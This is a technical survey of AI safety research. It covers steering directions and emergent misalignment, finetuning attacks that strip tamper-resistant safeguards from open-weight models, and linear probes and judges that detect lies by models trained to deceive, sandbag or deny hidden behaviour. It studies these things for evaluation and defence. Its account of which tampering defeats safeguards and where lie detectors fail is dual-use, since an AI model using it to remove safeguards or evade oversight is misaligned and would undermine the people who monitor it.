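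These effects are small and depend on which model is steered. The insecure-code direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800 in the original instruct model. At the same strength, a persona vector that Drake and Eberstadt built by Chen and colleagues' method made 11.5% of that model's answers misaligned. Yet ablating that vector from the medical model didn't reduce its misalignment. A vector can therefore be good at causing misalignment even if a finetuned model's misalignment doesn't depend on it.

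A vector for a different trait can also partly repair a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that gave 40.7% misaligned answers after finetuning on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty, with a vector from the original model, reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Although much of the misalignment remained, the steered model scored higher on an honesty benchmark than the original model had.

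### Adding, subtracting and removing a direction during training

Chen and colleagues' preventative steering adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait while the model is finetuned on data that would teach the trait, then removes the vector afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model does not need to move in that direction to fit the data. Steering a finished model away from the trait means subtracting the vector instead, so *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), an audit of the method, adds the vector during finetuning and subtracts it at inference.

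Concept-ablation finetuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions instead. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the steps. The researcher first finetunes the model normally, compares its activations before and after, and breaks the difference into components. A person or another model then selects the ones that represent the unwanted concept. The researcher finetunes the original model again, this time replacing each activation h at the chosen layers with

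h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the selected components. With one column, this is the familiar formula for directional ablation. Afterwards, the model runs without the ablation.

The effect on learning follows from the chain rule. Training updates the earlier layers using g, the gradient of the error with respect to the edited activation h′. If the edit adds a constant vector, h′ changes as h does, so g reaches the earlier layers unchanged and they can learn to offset the vector. If the edit removes a direction d, the gradient that reaches them through this activation is g − d(d·g), which has no component along d. Training then doesn't push the earlier layers to change their output along d at that point, although the model can still learn to use other directions or later layers.

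A simplified example shows why the sign matters. Suppose the model fits the training data best when its activation's component along the persona direction is 5, and this component is 1 in the original model.

| During training | Component the earlier layers learn to produce | Component after training, without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | 5 |
| Add 4 (preventative steering) | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 4 | 9 | 9 |
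| Remove the component | 1, since there is no signal to change it | 1 |

Real models can fit the data in other ways, so none of these results would be exact. But subtracting the unwanted direction during training leaves the finished model furthest along that direction, even though subtracting it at inference would move the activations away from it.

### When steering away backfires

Drake and Eberstadt found this reversal in practice. They fully finetuned two Qwen2.5 instruct models on bad medical advice while subtracting each model's persona direction from its activations, then removed the steering and tested the models. They used three training seeds at each size.

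| Model | Normal training | Persona direction subtracted | Random direction instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% misaligned | 49.7% | 15.5 to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% misaligned | 28.4% | 12.0% on average |

Subtracting the persona direction during training raised misalignment in every seed. The random directions lowered it or left it about the same, so disturbing the activations isn't harmful in itself. This is strong evidence that the persona direction affects what the model learns from bad medical advice, and that a developer who used the same sign in training as at inference could make the model considerably worse.

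Removing the direction during training had the opposite effect on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues had already reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They then removed only their own single persona direction while training LoRA adapters on the same data. Across three seeds, misalignment fell from 4.75–5.50% to 0.75–1.62%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.38–6.00%. The model mostly kept the narrow skill of writing insecure code. In the run that compared the two, 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, against 10.4% for the model trained without a random direction.

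Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to the training data, as they did the difference between LoRA and full finetuning. If the persona is only a shortcut to writing insecure code, blocking it pushes training towards the narrow skill. In bad medical advice the harm is explicit, and they think the persona is part of the solution. Steering away from the persona opposes something the data strongly rewards, so training compensates by moving the weights further towards it.

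Some of their other results fit this explanation. When they used the training prompt to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, a technique called inoculation, misalignment fell to zero in all three seeds. An innocent explanation for the code would make the persona unnecessary. Nadaf notes, however, that prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. In models trained on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the weight change, and misalignment returned gradually as they kept more of them. This suggests that many directions in the weights contribute, as their explanation requires.

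But the experiments on the two datasets also differed in method. For insecure code, they removed the component along the direction and trained with LoRA, while for bad medical advice they subtracted a constant vector and trained all the weights. They also intervened at different layers. The chain-rule argument predicts that subtraction can backfire on any data that rewards the persona, and they found that insecure code rewarded it at the start of training. The type of edit could therefore explain much of what they attribute to the data.

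Nadaf's results also support this. Removing a persona subspace (several directions at once) during finetuning left 0.0% of answers misaligned, compared with 27.5% for a random subspace. So the data did cause misalignment, and removing the persona directions prevented it with no sign of compensation. Settling the question would require testing both subtraction and removal on both datasets, with the same training method and layers.

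Drake and Eberstadt also added the persona direction while fully finetuning the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. After they removed the steering, 0.50% of answers were misaligned, the same as after finetuning without steering, and a random direction gave 0.58%. They take this as evidence that a direction which causes misalignment at inference can't install it during training. But there was little reason to expect a rise, because preventative steering is based on the idea that adding a direction during training reduces the pressure to learn it. The experiment also couldn't have shown a protective effect, because misalignment was already close to zero without steering. Adding the direction during training on bad medical advice would be a much better test of preventative steering.

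Methods that prevent emergent misalignment during training may also stop working eventually. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discourages finetuning from strengthening a fixed set of internal features that control misalignment. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data without making the model worse at the intended task. But when training continued long enough, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. The data still pushes the model towards the misaligned behaviour when these features are blocked, so a developer who uses such a method needs to test the model again after any further training on similar data.

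## Safeguards tested against one kind of tampering and met by another

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can prompt, steer or finetune the model, and some people will do so to remove its safeguards. Researchers call such changes to weights or activations "tampering". The developer can test only a limited set of attacks before release, and must judge from those results whether a safeguard will withstand whatever attack someone chooses later.

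### TAR and its simulated attackers

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) was an early attempt at a safeguard that survives finetuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first suppressed a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, then trained the model against simulated attackers. In each round, a simulated attacker finetunes the model to bring the knowledge back, and the defender adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after attack A, training minimizes

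λ · (average of L(A(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + μ · R(θ),

where L is high if the attacked model makes confident predictions about the subject, R is high if the defended model has lost other abilities, and λ and μ set the balance.

The choice of L matters a great deal. When L rewarded a high error for the attacker, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and stay low afterwards, which met the objective without stopping the attacker.

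On multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity, where guessing gets 25%, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% without a safeguard and 28.1% with TAR. Averaged over 26 finetuning attacks, the TAR model's score rose to only 35.2%. Models safeguarded with two earlier unlearning methods also started at about 30%, but rose to 61.3% and 64.9%. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The average over 26 attacks is a poor measure of robustness to any one kind of attack. All six attacks simulated in the biosecurity training changed every weight, and so did 24 of the 26 test attacks. The other two used LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was unevenly robust to parameter-efficient finetuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, and attribute this to the choice of attacks in training. If a safeguard held the score to 30% in 24 tests and let it return to 70% in two, the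 average would be only 33%.

### Why protection depends on the simulated attacks

A model trained to resist full finetuning can still be vulnerable to LoRA, because that training covers only a few full finetuning runs, each following one path through the space of possible weights.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both zero at release, and every simulated attack moves it from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Training makes the model harmless along that line. A longer attack might end at (2, 0), and a different kind of attack at (0, 1). Neither point enters the average that training minimizes, so any protection there is a side effect. TAR did show some protection of this kind, since most of its test attacks failed even though they ran about eight times as long as the simulated ones.

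Earlier versions of TAR had failed against a particular kind of attack, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the training. In the two tests that used this kind of attack, the score after the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 tests fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the other 24 improved by about 8 points on average. The added training therefore helped against other attacks too, but much less than against the kind included in training.

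After TAR's release, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that its robustness to the longest attacks depended even on the random order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues then found that a software bug had made their tests reuse orders from training. With the bug fixed, the protection was consistent against attacks of the usual length but varied against attacks twice as long.

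TAR is not unusual in this respect. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against malicious finetuning and found that each relies on a limited model of the attacker. Some assume a disturbance of bounded size, and some simulate a short attack, as TAR does. Others scramble the harmful information the model holds at the time, or train the model so that learning harmful behaviour damages its general abilities. Once the weights are public, attackers don't have to keep to these assumptions.

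Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models by running one attack for longer at three learning rates. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 72 defended runs ended higher than they began, by 0.372 on average. In the strongest attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. One defence kept another model below 0.07 throughout, but that model was also much less capable from the start. The study is good evidence about longer attacks, but it ran each attack once and used only LoRA, so it can't show whether full finetuning would have done more damage.

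Longer simulated attacks should help if short ones are the problem. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which records the weight change δ from a long simulated attack and trains the model to stay safe both with and without δ added to its weights. Simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER reuses each δ for many updates.

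After full finetuning on harmful data, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 56.0% of requests on one benchmark. Two defences designed mainly for parameter-efficient finetuning did no better, with rates of 57.4% and 72.6%, while PATCHER reduced the rate to 18.2%. But when the attacker's data came from a different source, the rate was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER protects against longer attacks than earlier defences did, but its protection still depends heavily on the data used in the simulation.

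### Eleven tests on 65 models

Defence papers usually test one new method against attacks its inventors chose. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead applied the same eleven tests to 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made 64 of these by suppressing hazardous biology knowledge with eight unlearning methods and saving eight snapshots from each training run. The 65th was a TAR model that its developers had released.

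Five of the tests searched for inputs that would bring the knowledge back. The other six were tampering tests. Two disturbed the model's internal vectors, one deleted the least important weights (pruning), and one finetuned the model on harmless text. The last two, which matter most here, finetuned it on biology text, one with LoRA and one by changing all the weights.

A safeguard can fare quite differently against prompts and against tampering, as these results for five of the eight methods show. They give the accuracy of each method's best snapshot on the biology questions, where the untreated model scores 70% and guessing gets 25%.

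| Method | How it suppresses the knowledge | Before any test | After the best input-based test | After the best tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Sends activations on the topic in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on the topic resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
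| RMU | Disturbs activations on the topic | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | Trains against simulated finetuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For the other three methods, accuracy after the best tampering test was 64 to 67%. Someone who tested only inputs would have judged representation rerouting almost perfect, because the best of the five input-based tests recovered just two points. Finetuning recovered nearly everything and took less computation than most of the input searches. TAR was the exception, but its resistance is of little practical use because it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

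### Three components

Che and colleagues then asked how well a model's score on one of the eleven tests predicts its scores on the others. A model's score on a test is its gain in accuracy under that test. They used principal component analysis to look for a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models.

Suppose three models gain 2, 4 and 6 points in one test and 3, 6 and 9 in another. The second gain is always one and a half times the first, so one number per model is enough to calculate both, and one component explains all of the variation. If the gains in the two tests were unrelated, the analysis would need two components.

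Three components explained 89% of the variation in the 65 models' robustness to the eleven tests, so this robustness is much closer to three separate properties than to eleven. The analysis gave more weight to models that had lost the biology knowledge without losing other abilities. The strongest component mainly separated the two finetuning tests on biology text from the other nine, so resistance to finetuning seems to be partly a separate property.

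The 89% probably makes robustness look somewhat simpler than it is. Snapshots from the same training run resemble each other, so the sample was effectively eight families of models and one extra. Che and colleagues also didn't rescale the tests to have equal variation, which gives tests with large effects more influence. When they repeated the analysis on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, three components explained 96% of the variation. A high percentage is less impressive with so few models, because nine models can differ along at most eight directions.

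Results on the input-based tests correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so passing all five is not much better evidence than passing one or two. The tampering tests agreed less, both with each other and with the input-based tests, so they add information that another search for prompts would not.

### Finetuning as a conservative estimate

A search for harmful prompts can only show that a model is at least as bad as the worst result found. If p is that result and w is the worst that any prompt could achieve, then p ≤ w, and nobody knows the size of the gap. Che and colleagues borrow an idea from engineers, who test a bridge with heavier loads than it will carry in use. If finetuning always recovers at least as much as any prompt could, then its result t gives an upper limit, w ≤ t, and a model that passes the finetuning test should be safe from prompts too.

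The stronger of the two finetuning tests on biology text matched or beat the best of the five input-based tests on 64 of the 65 models. Taking the stronger of the two matters because LoRA and full finetuning succeeded on different models.

This result shows that t was at least as large as p, the worst result found, but not that it exceeds w, because a better search might find a worse prompt. The UK AI Security Institute therefore supplied its own input-based test, which the authors from outside the institute could not see. Finetuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This is good support for the idea, but the number of exceptions rose from one to five with the new test.

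Resistance to a finetuning attack is therefore much better evidence of resistance to prompts than the reverse, because prompts rarely achieved more than finetuning did. Representation rerouting shows how little can be inferred about finetuning from resistance to prompts. Similarly, the Llama model that resisted the "Here" prompt gave way to steering.

The reassuring direction helps only if some model passes the finetuning test, and none of the useful models did. For representation rerouting, the two limits are 28% and 66%, and a developer who wants to offer the model only through a chat window still doesn't know where between them the worst prompt lies. The developer can't tell from the conservative estimate whether the model is safe from prompts but easy to finetune, or whether nobody has found its worst prompt yet.

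Other tampering tests are more informative for that developer. Pruning and finetuning on harmless text recovered less knowledge, but their results correlated with those of the input-based tests, including the institute's. Using tampering tests among the four predictors in a regression raised the correlation with the worst input-based result from 0.77 to 0.83, but didn't consistently improve predictions of the average input-based result.

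### Exceptions to the ordering

The finding that finetuning outperforms prompting comes from particular tests and has exceptions. In the experiment on refusals, finetuning did at least as well as the best input-based test on eight of nine models. The ninth had been finetuned to comply with any request. On the biology questions, prompts raised the untreated Llama model's score to 75%, while tampering raised it only to 71%. These two exceptions matter little because neither model had a safeguard for finetuning to remove.

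A more serious exception is Cascade, a test by the company Haize Labs that attacks a model over several turns of conversation. Finetuning results correlated with Cascade's but generally did not exceed them. The comparison somewhat disadvantages finetuning, because Che and colleagues evaluated the finetuned models on single requests. But since real users can also hold conversations, a limit derived from single requests may be too low.

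The results also carried over poorly from one task to another. The institute had a different test of biology capabilities, and the increase in a model's score on the original questions after tampering was mostly a weak predictor of its result on that test. A developer would have to repeat the tampering tests for each capability of concern.

It is unclear whether finetuning and prompts exploit the same weaknesses. Che and colleagues suggest in their main analysis that the attacks work through related mechanisms, because so few components explain the results, but in an appendix they attribute the weaker correlations to distinct mechanisms. The correlations don't show whether the mechanism is shared, since two tests can give correlated results for different reasons. The conservative estimate requires only that finetuning achieve more than prompts do, whatever the mechanism. But without a shared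 mechanism, there is less reason to expect this to hold for new models, and all the models in the study derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The model that best resists finetuning may not be the one that best resists prompts, even where finetuning does more damage than prompts to every model. Tamirisa and colleagues also applied TAR to refusals and measured how often a fixed set of jailbreak prompts succeeded before and after finetuning. On models derived from Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 1.4% to 84.8% with representation rerouting, from 14.7% to 72.5% with ordinary refusal training, and from 31.4% to 63.9% with TAR. Finetuning reversed the ranking, so a developer who chose a safeguard using only one of the tests would have picked the one that did worst on the other.

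PATCHER's results are more encouraging. It trains only against changes to the weights, but it also had the lowest attack success rate in all three prompt-based tests. In one of them, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time against PATCHER, 53.5% against ordinary safety training, and 47.0% against a defence trained on disturbed activations. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in these tests, but in this study it was also by far the worst against finetuning, so its results don't show that a model can resist finetuning and still fail against prompts. Training against finetuning can improve resistance to prompts, but the TAR refusal model shows that developers can't rely on it to do so.

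### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent comparison, with nine tampering tests run on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Earlier papers used different attacks and measures, which made their claims hard to compare. TamperBench tries 40 configurations of each attack on each model and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search sometimes chose models that complied with everything but had lost most of their abilities, including one whose score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

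A judge model scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be for a harmful request. No model passed, as the most harmful attack on each one averaged above 0.74. Across all the models, full finetuning and LoRA had almost the same average (0.82 and 0.81). Attacks on the internal vectors elicited comparatively little harm from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so another form of tampering is not necessarily a stronger test than finetuning, or a good basis for a conservative estimate. In more limited experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, LoRA was at least as harmful as on the smaller models of the same families.

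Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the model with this defence scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised the score to 24%. With CRL, another defence, the harm after finetuning on harmless data fell from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average for malicious attacks stayed at 0.85. Testing CRL only on harmless data would therefore have suggested some protection, even though it did not lower the average harm from malicious attacks.

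Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Most barely changed the results, and two that did change the Llama models mainly damaged their general abilities. One could object that several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so they tuned two of them against a deliberately weakened LoRA attack. On Qwen3-8B, a tuned defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, neither defence, tuned or untuned, brought the score below 0.82 on any of the three models.

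Both attacks used LoRA finetuning, so a robustness result can fail to carry over even when only the strength of the intervention changes. Booster's 0.07 is a success for a company that offers finetuning to customers and can limit what they do, but it is almost no evidence about the robustness of released weights.

TamperBench tests only safeguards that work by making a model refuse. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of stopping it from refusing, and TamperBench's results don't show how hard that would be.

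## Lie detectors built on prompted lying and tested on trained lying

Safeguards can fail, so developers also want to know when a model is lying about what it knows or has done. Researchers have built lie detectors for this, mostly using models prompted to lie. The lies that worry developers most would come from training or arise without anyone asking for them, so a detector is useful only if it also works on those.

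### How a lie detector works

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To build a linear probe that detects lies, a researcher collects lies and honest answers and records the model's activation h for each at some layer. Training then chooses w and b so that the score w·h + b is higher for lies than for honest answers. Other detectors classify the model's replies to follow-up questions, or use a second language model to judge the transcript.

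The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

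AUROC measures only the ranking, but a developer who wants to flag lies also has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, this detector would flag nothing. It would classify 0% of the lies and 100% of the honest answers correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to instruct it to. If the model can answer a trivia question and a system prompt tells it to answer wrongly, the researcher knows that the wrong answer is a lie. It is much harder to be sure that a wrong answer is a lie when it comes from training.

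### Trained liars that know the truth

A model finetuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting what they said. For several families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. In one case, they wrote that their models, which were trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

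Another organism had learned to treat every user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. On new tasks, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Many of the organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is bad at describing itself. Even without such training, Llama wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions, for instance by saying it had a hidden objective. If a detector fails on an organism like these, the detector may be bad or the organism may not be lying.

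Cooney and colleagues therefore built belief-verified organisms, which are models trained to lie, with separate evidence that they believe what they deny. They made 13 of these models, covering seven types, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. Some believe the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others secretly promote themselves or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English.

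For each type, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and how to deny it. They collected the prompted model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model make small edits, and finetuned the original model on the edited responses, without the system prompt. They dropped responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, one finetuned model reasons that the user is female and writes "contente". When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender but should deny it, and does so.

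Because the training data included this reasoning, an organism might just be repeating it. To check, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender and mathematics organisms tasks unlike those in training, where the belief mattered but nobody mentioned it. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one, compared with 49% for one of the better earlier organisms. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. This is reasonable evidence that the beliefs generalize, but the check doesn't test whether they survive argument, which Slocum and colleagues did test for implanted facts.

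### From prompted to trained lies

Three of the four detectors in the study were trained on prompted lies. The Apollo probe, an existing method, is trained on activations recorded while the model states facts under an honest or dishonest system prompt. The unrelated-questions detector asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and classifies the pattern of answers. The new Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". Its training data includes lies followed by each answer, so the word alone doesn't show whether the model lied.

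Cooney and colleagues trained these detectors separately for every model, including each organism, so none of them had to work on activations from a different model. The prompted test used wrong answers to trivia questions under 64 different dishonest prompts. These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
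|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the collapse in balanced accuracy comes from where the thresholds were set. The researchers chose each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of answers to everyday requests. On trained lies, the Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but that threshold separated the two poorly. The choice of threshold also affected an earlier result for this probe. Its inventors reported that it caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting an apparent error in how the published code set the threshold. Even with an ideal threshold, an AUROC of 0.75 is far too low to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

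The fourth detector, a judge model that reads the chain of thought (the written reasoning) as well as the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, down from 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models. This was a much smaller decline than the other detectors showed. However, the test favours the judge because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning reveals the belief. The result is very weak evidence of how well the judge would detect lies by a model that keeps them out of its reasoning.

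The prompted and trained lies in the table also differ in content, since the prompted ones were wrong trivia answers and the trained ones were mostly a model's denials of its own behaviour or knowledge. To separate the effect of content from that of training, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompts about the user's gender to an original Qwen model, so that prompting produced the same denials. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.50 and 0.51 in balanced accuracy, so they fail on this kind of lie even when it is prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its decline on the finetuned gender organisms seems to come from the finetuning. This is the best evidence in the study that trained lies are harder to detect than prompted ones, but it comes from one detector, one kind of denial and one base model.

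The organisms may also be easier to catch than other trained liars. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the organisms learned from transcripts of prompted behaviour and probably still resemble a prompted model in some ways. A model that learned to lie because reinforcement learning rewarded lying might represent its lies differently, and these results can't show how well a detector would work on it. The study also found that all four detectors improved with model capability, across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, but those tests used only prompted lies, so they can't show this either.

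### Lies that nobody asked for

Some lies arise without an instruction to lie or training meant to produce them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where such lies matter directly, in which a model is trained towards the replies that labellers prefer. A probe flags suspicious replies for a more careful labeller, and a lie that it misses may be rewarded.

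In their scenarios, an assistant has been told about something embarrassing, such as a data breach, and a user asks a related question. The researchers got most of the lies by adding an instruction like "Please be deceptive in your response", but the models also told some without one. Across all the lies, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion.

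Those scores are almost no guide to how well the probe detects spontaneous lies, because only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous. A detector that ranked every instructed lie perfectly and guessed on the rest would still score 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger. Hollinsworth and colleagues then separated the two groups and compared each lie with the truthful reply to the same question. The probe ranked the lie higher 90 to 100% of the time for instructed lies, but only 53 to 72% of the time for spontaneous ones. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

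Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism. One reply labeled deceptive admitted, in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, that explosives had passed through a checkpoint. A judge model assigned the labels, so some of these replies may not be lies. Still, misleading by emphasis seems to be these models' default, and a detector that catches only blatant lies would miss it.

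*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports much better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B. The model told the instructed lies when prompted to deceive, and the spontaneous ones in scenarios that only gave it a reason to deceive.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.980 |
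| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.934 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.893 |

A probe trained on spontaneous lies loses almost nothing on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies, the more usual approach, score about four points lower on spontaneous lies than probes trained on spontaneous lies do. That gap is for the best choice of token positions. Probes that also had to name the type of lie did far worse. Those trained on instructed lies recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can also find the more obvious traces of instructed lies. Luikham also suggests that the noisier labels for spontaneous lies kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting.

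It isn't clear why this probe did so much better on spontaneous lies than Hollinsworth and colleagues' did. Luikham did not compare lies and honest replies within the same scenario, so the probe could have learned which scenarios tend to produce lies. But a probe that read the activations just before the reply began was barely better than chance, which is evidence against this explanation. A more likely explanation is that the lies were clearer, because a judge model had filtered them. The study covers one model and invented scenarios, so it shows that good transfer is possible, but not that it is typical.

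### Directions shared by several kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor transfer between two kinds of lie doesn't show that a model represents them in unrelated ways. The paper trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes did equally badly when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

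However, when Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds together, it did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. So there was a direction that separates truth from falsehood across all of them, which they had not found by training on one kind. In their account, a model has truth directions ranging from very general to specific to one kind of statement, and a probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of these.

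They could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of the probes. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all directions in activation space alike, although activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues used

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives more weight to directions along which they vary. For example, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if activations vary nine times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, Σ = diag(9, 1) and the similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. The two probes then mostly agree in practice. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

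These results are encouraging, but the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds. They also found that ordinary chat training moved sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in the activation space of the 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on the other kinds of statement reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

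### The intervention, the kind of lie or the training data

Instructed lies are convenient training data, but they make it easy for a probe to learn something other than lying. In many datasets the system prompt reveals whether the answer will be a lie, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples where such a shortcut gives the wrong result. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience instead of honesty will classify the true answer as a lie and the false one as honest. Other tests made false answers more likely than true ones, or assigned the model a character who privately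 believes something false.

All eight probes failed at least one test. They were all linear and differed mainly in their training data. A new linear probe trained on simple facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, did best overall, which is good evidence that better data helps. However, von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, even in role-play. Readers who don't consider role-play to be lying would judge some of the failures on the role-play data less harshly.

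A detector can also score well by relying on wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined one dataset from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open models. In this dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. A standard probe scored 0.12, so it usually rated the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. Checking whether the reply denied knowledge scored 0.916 without using any activations, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a detector can distinguish a lie from an honest "I do not know".

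Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest denials that used the same sentence. They also built a direction from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. On models finetuned to hide the user's gender, it beat random directions by only a few hundredths for Llama and failed for Mistral.

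For these finetuned liars, they added a control that would improve any test on trained lying. They had the original model read the finetuned model's transcripts and ran the detector on the original model's activations. If the detector still separates lies from honest answers, it is responding to the text. If it separates them only on the finetuned model's activations, it is responding to something about the finetuned model.

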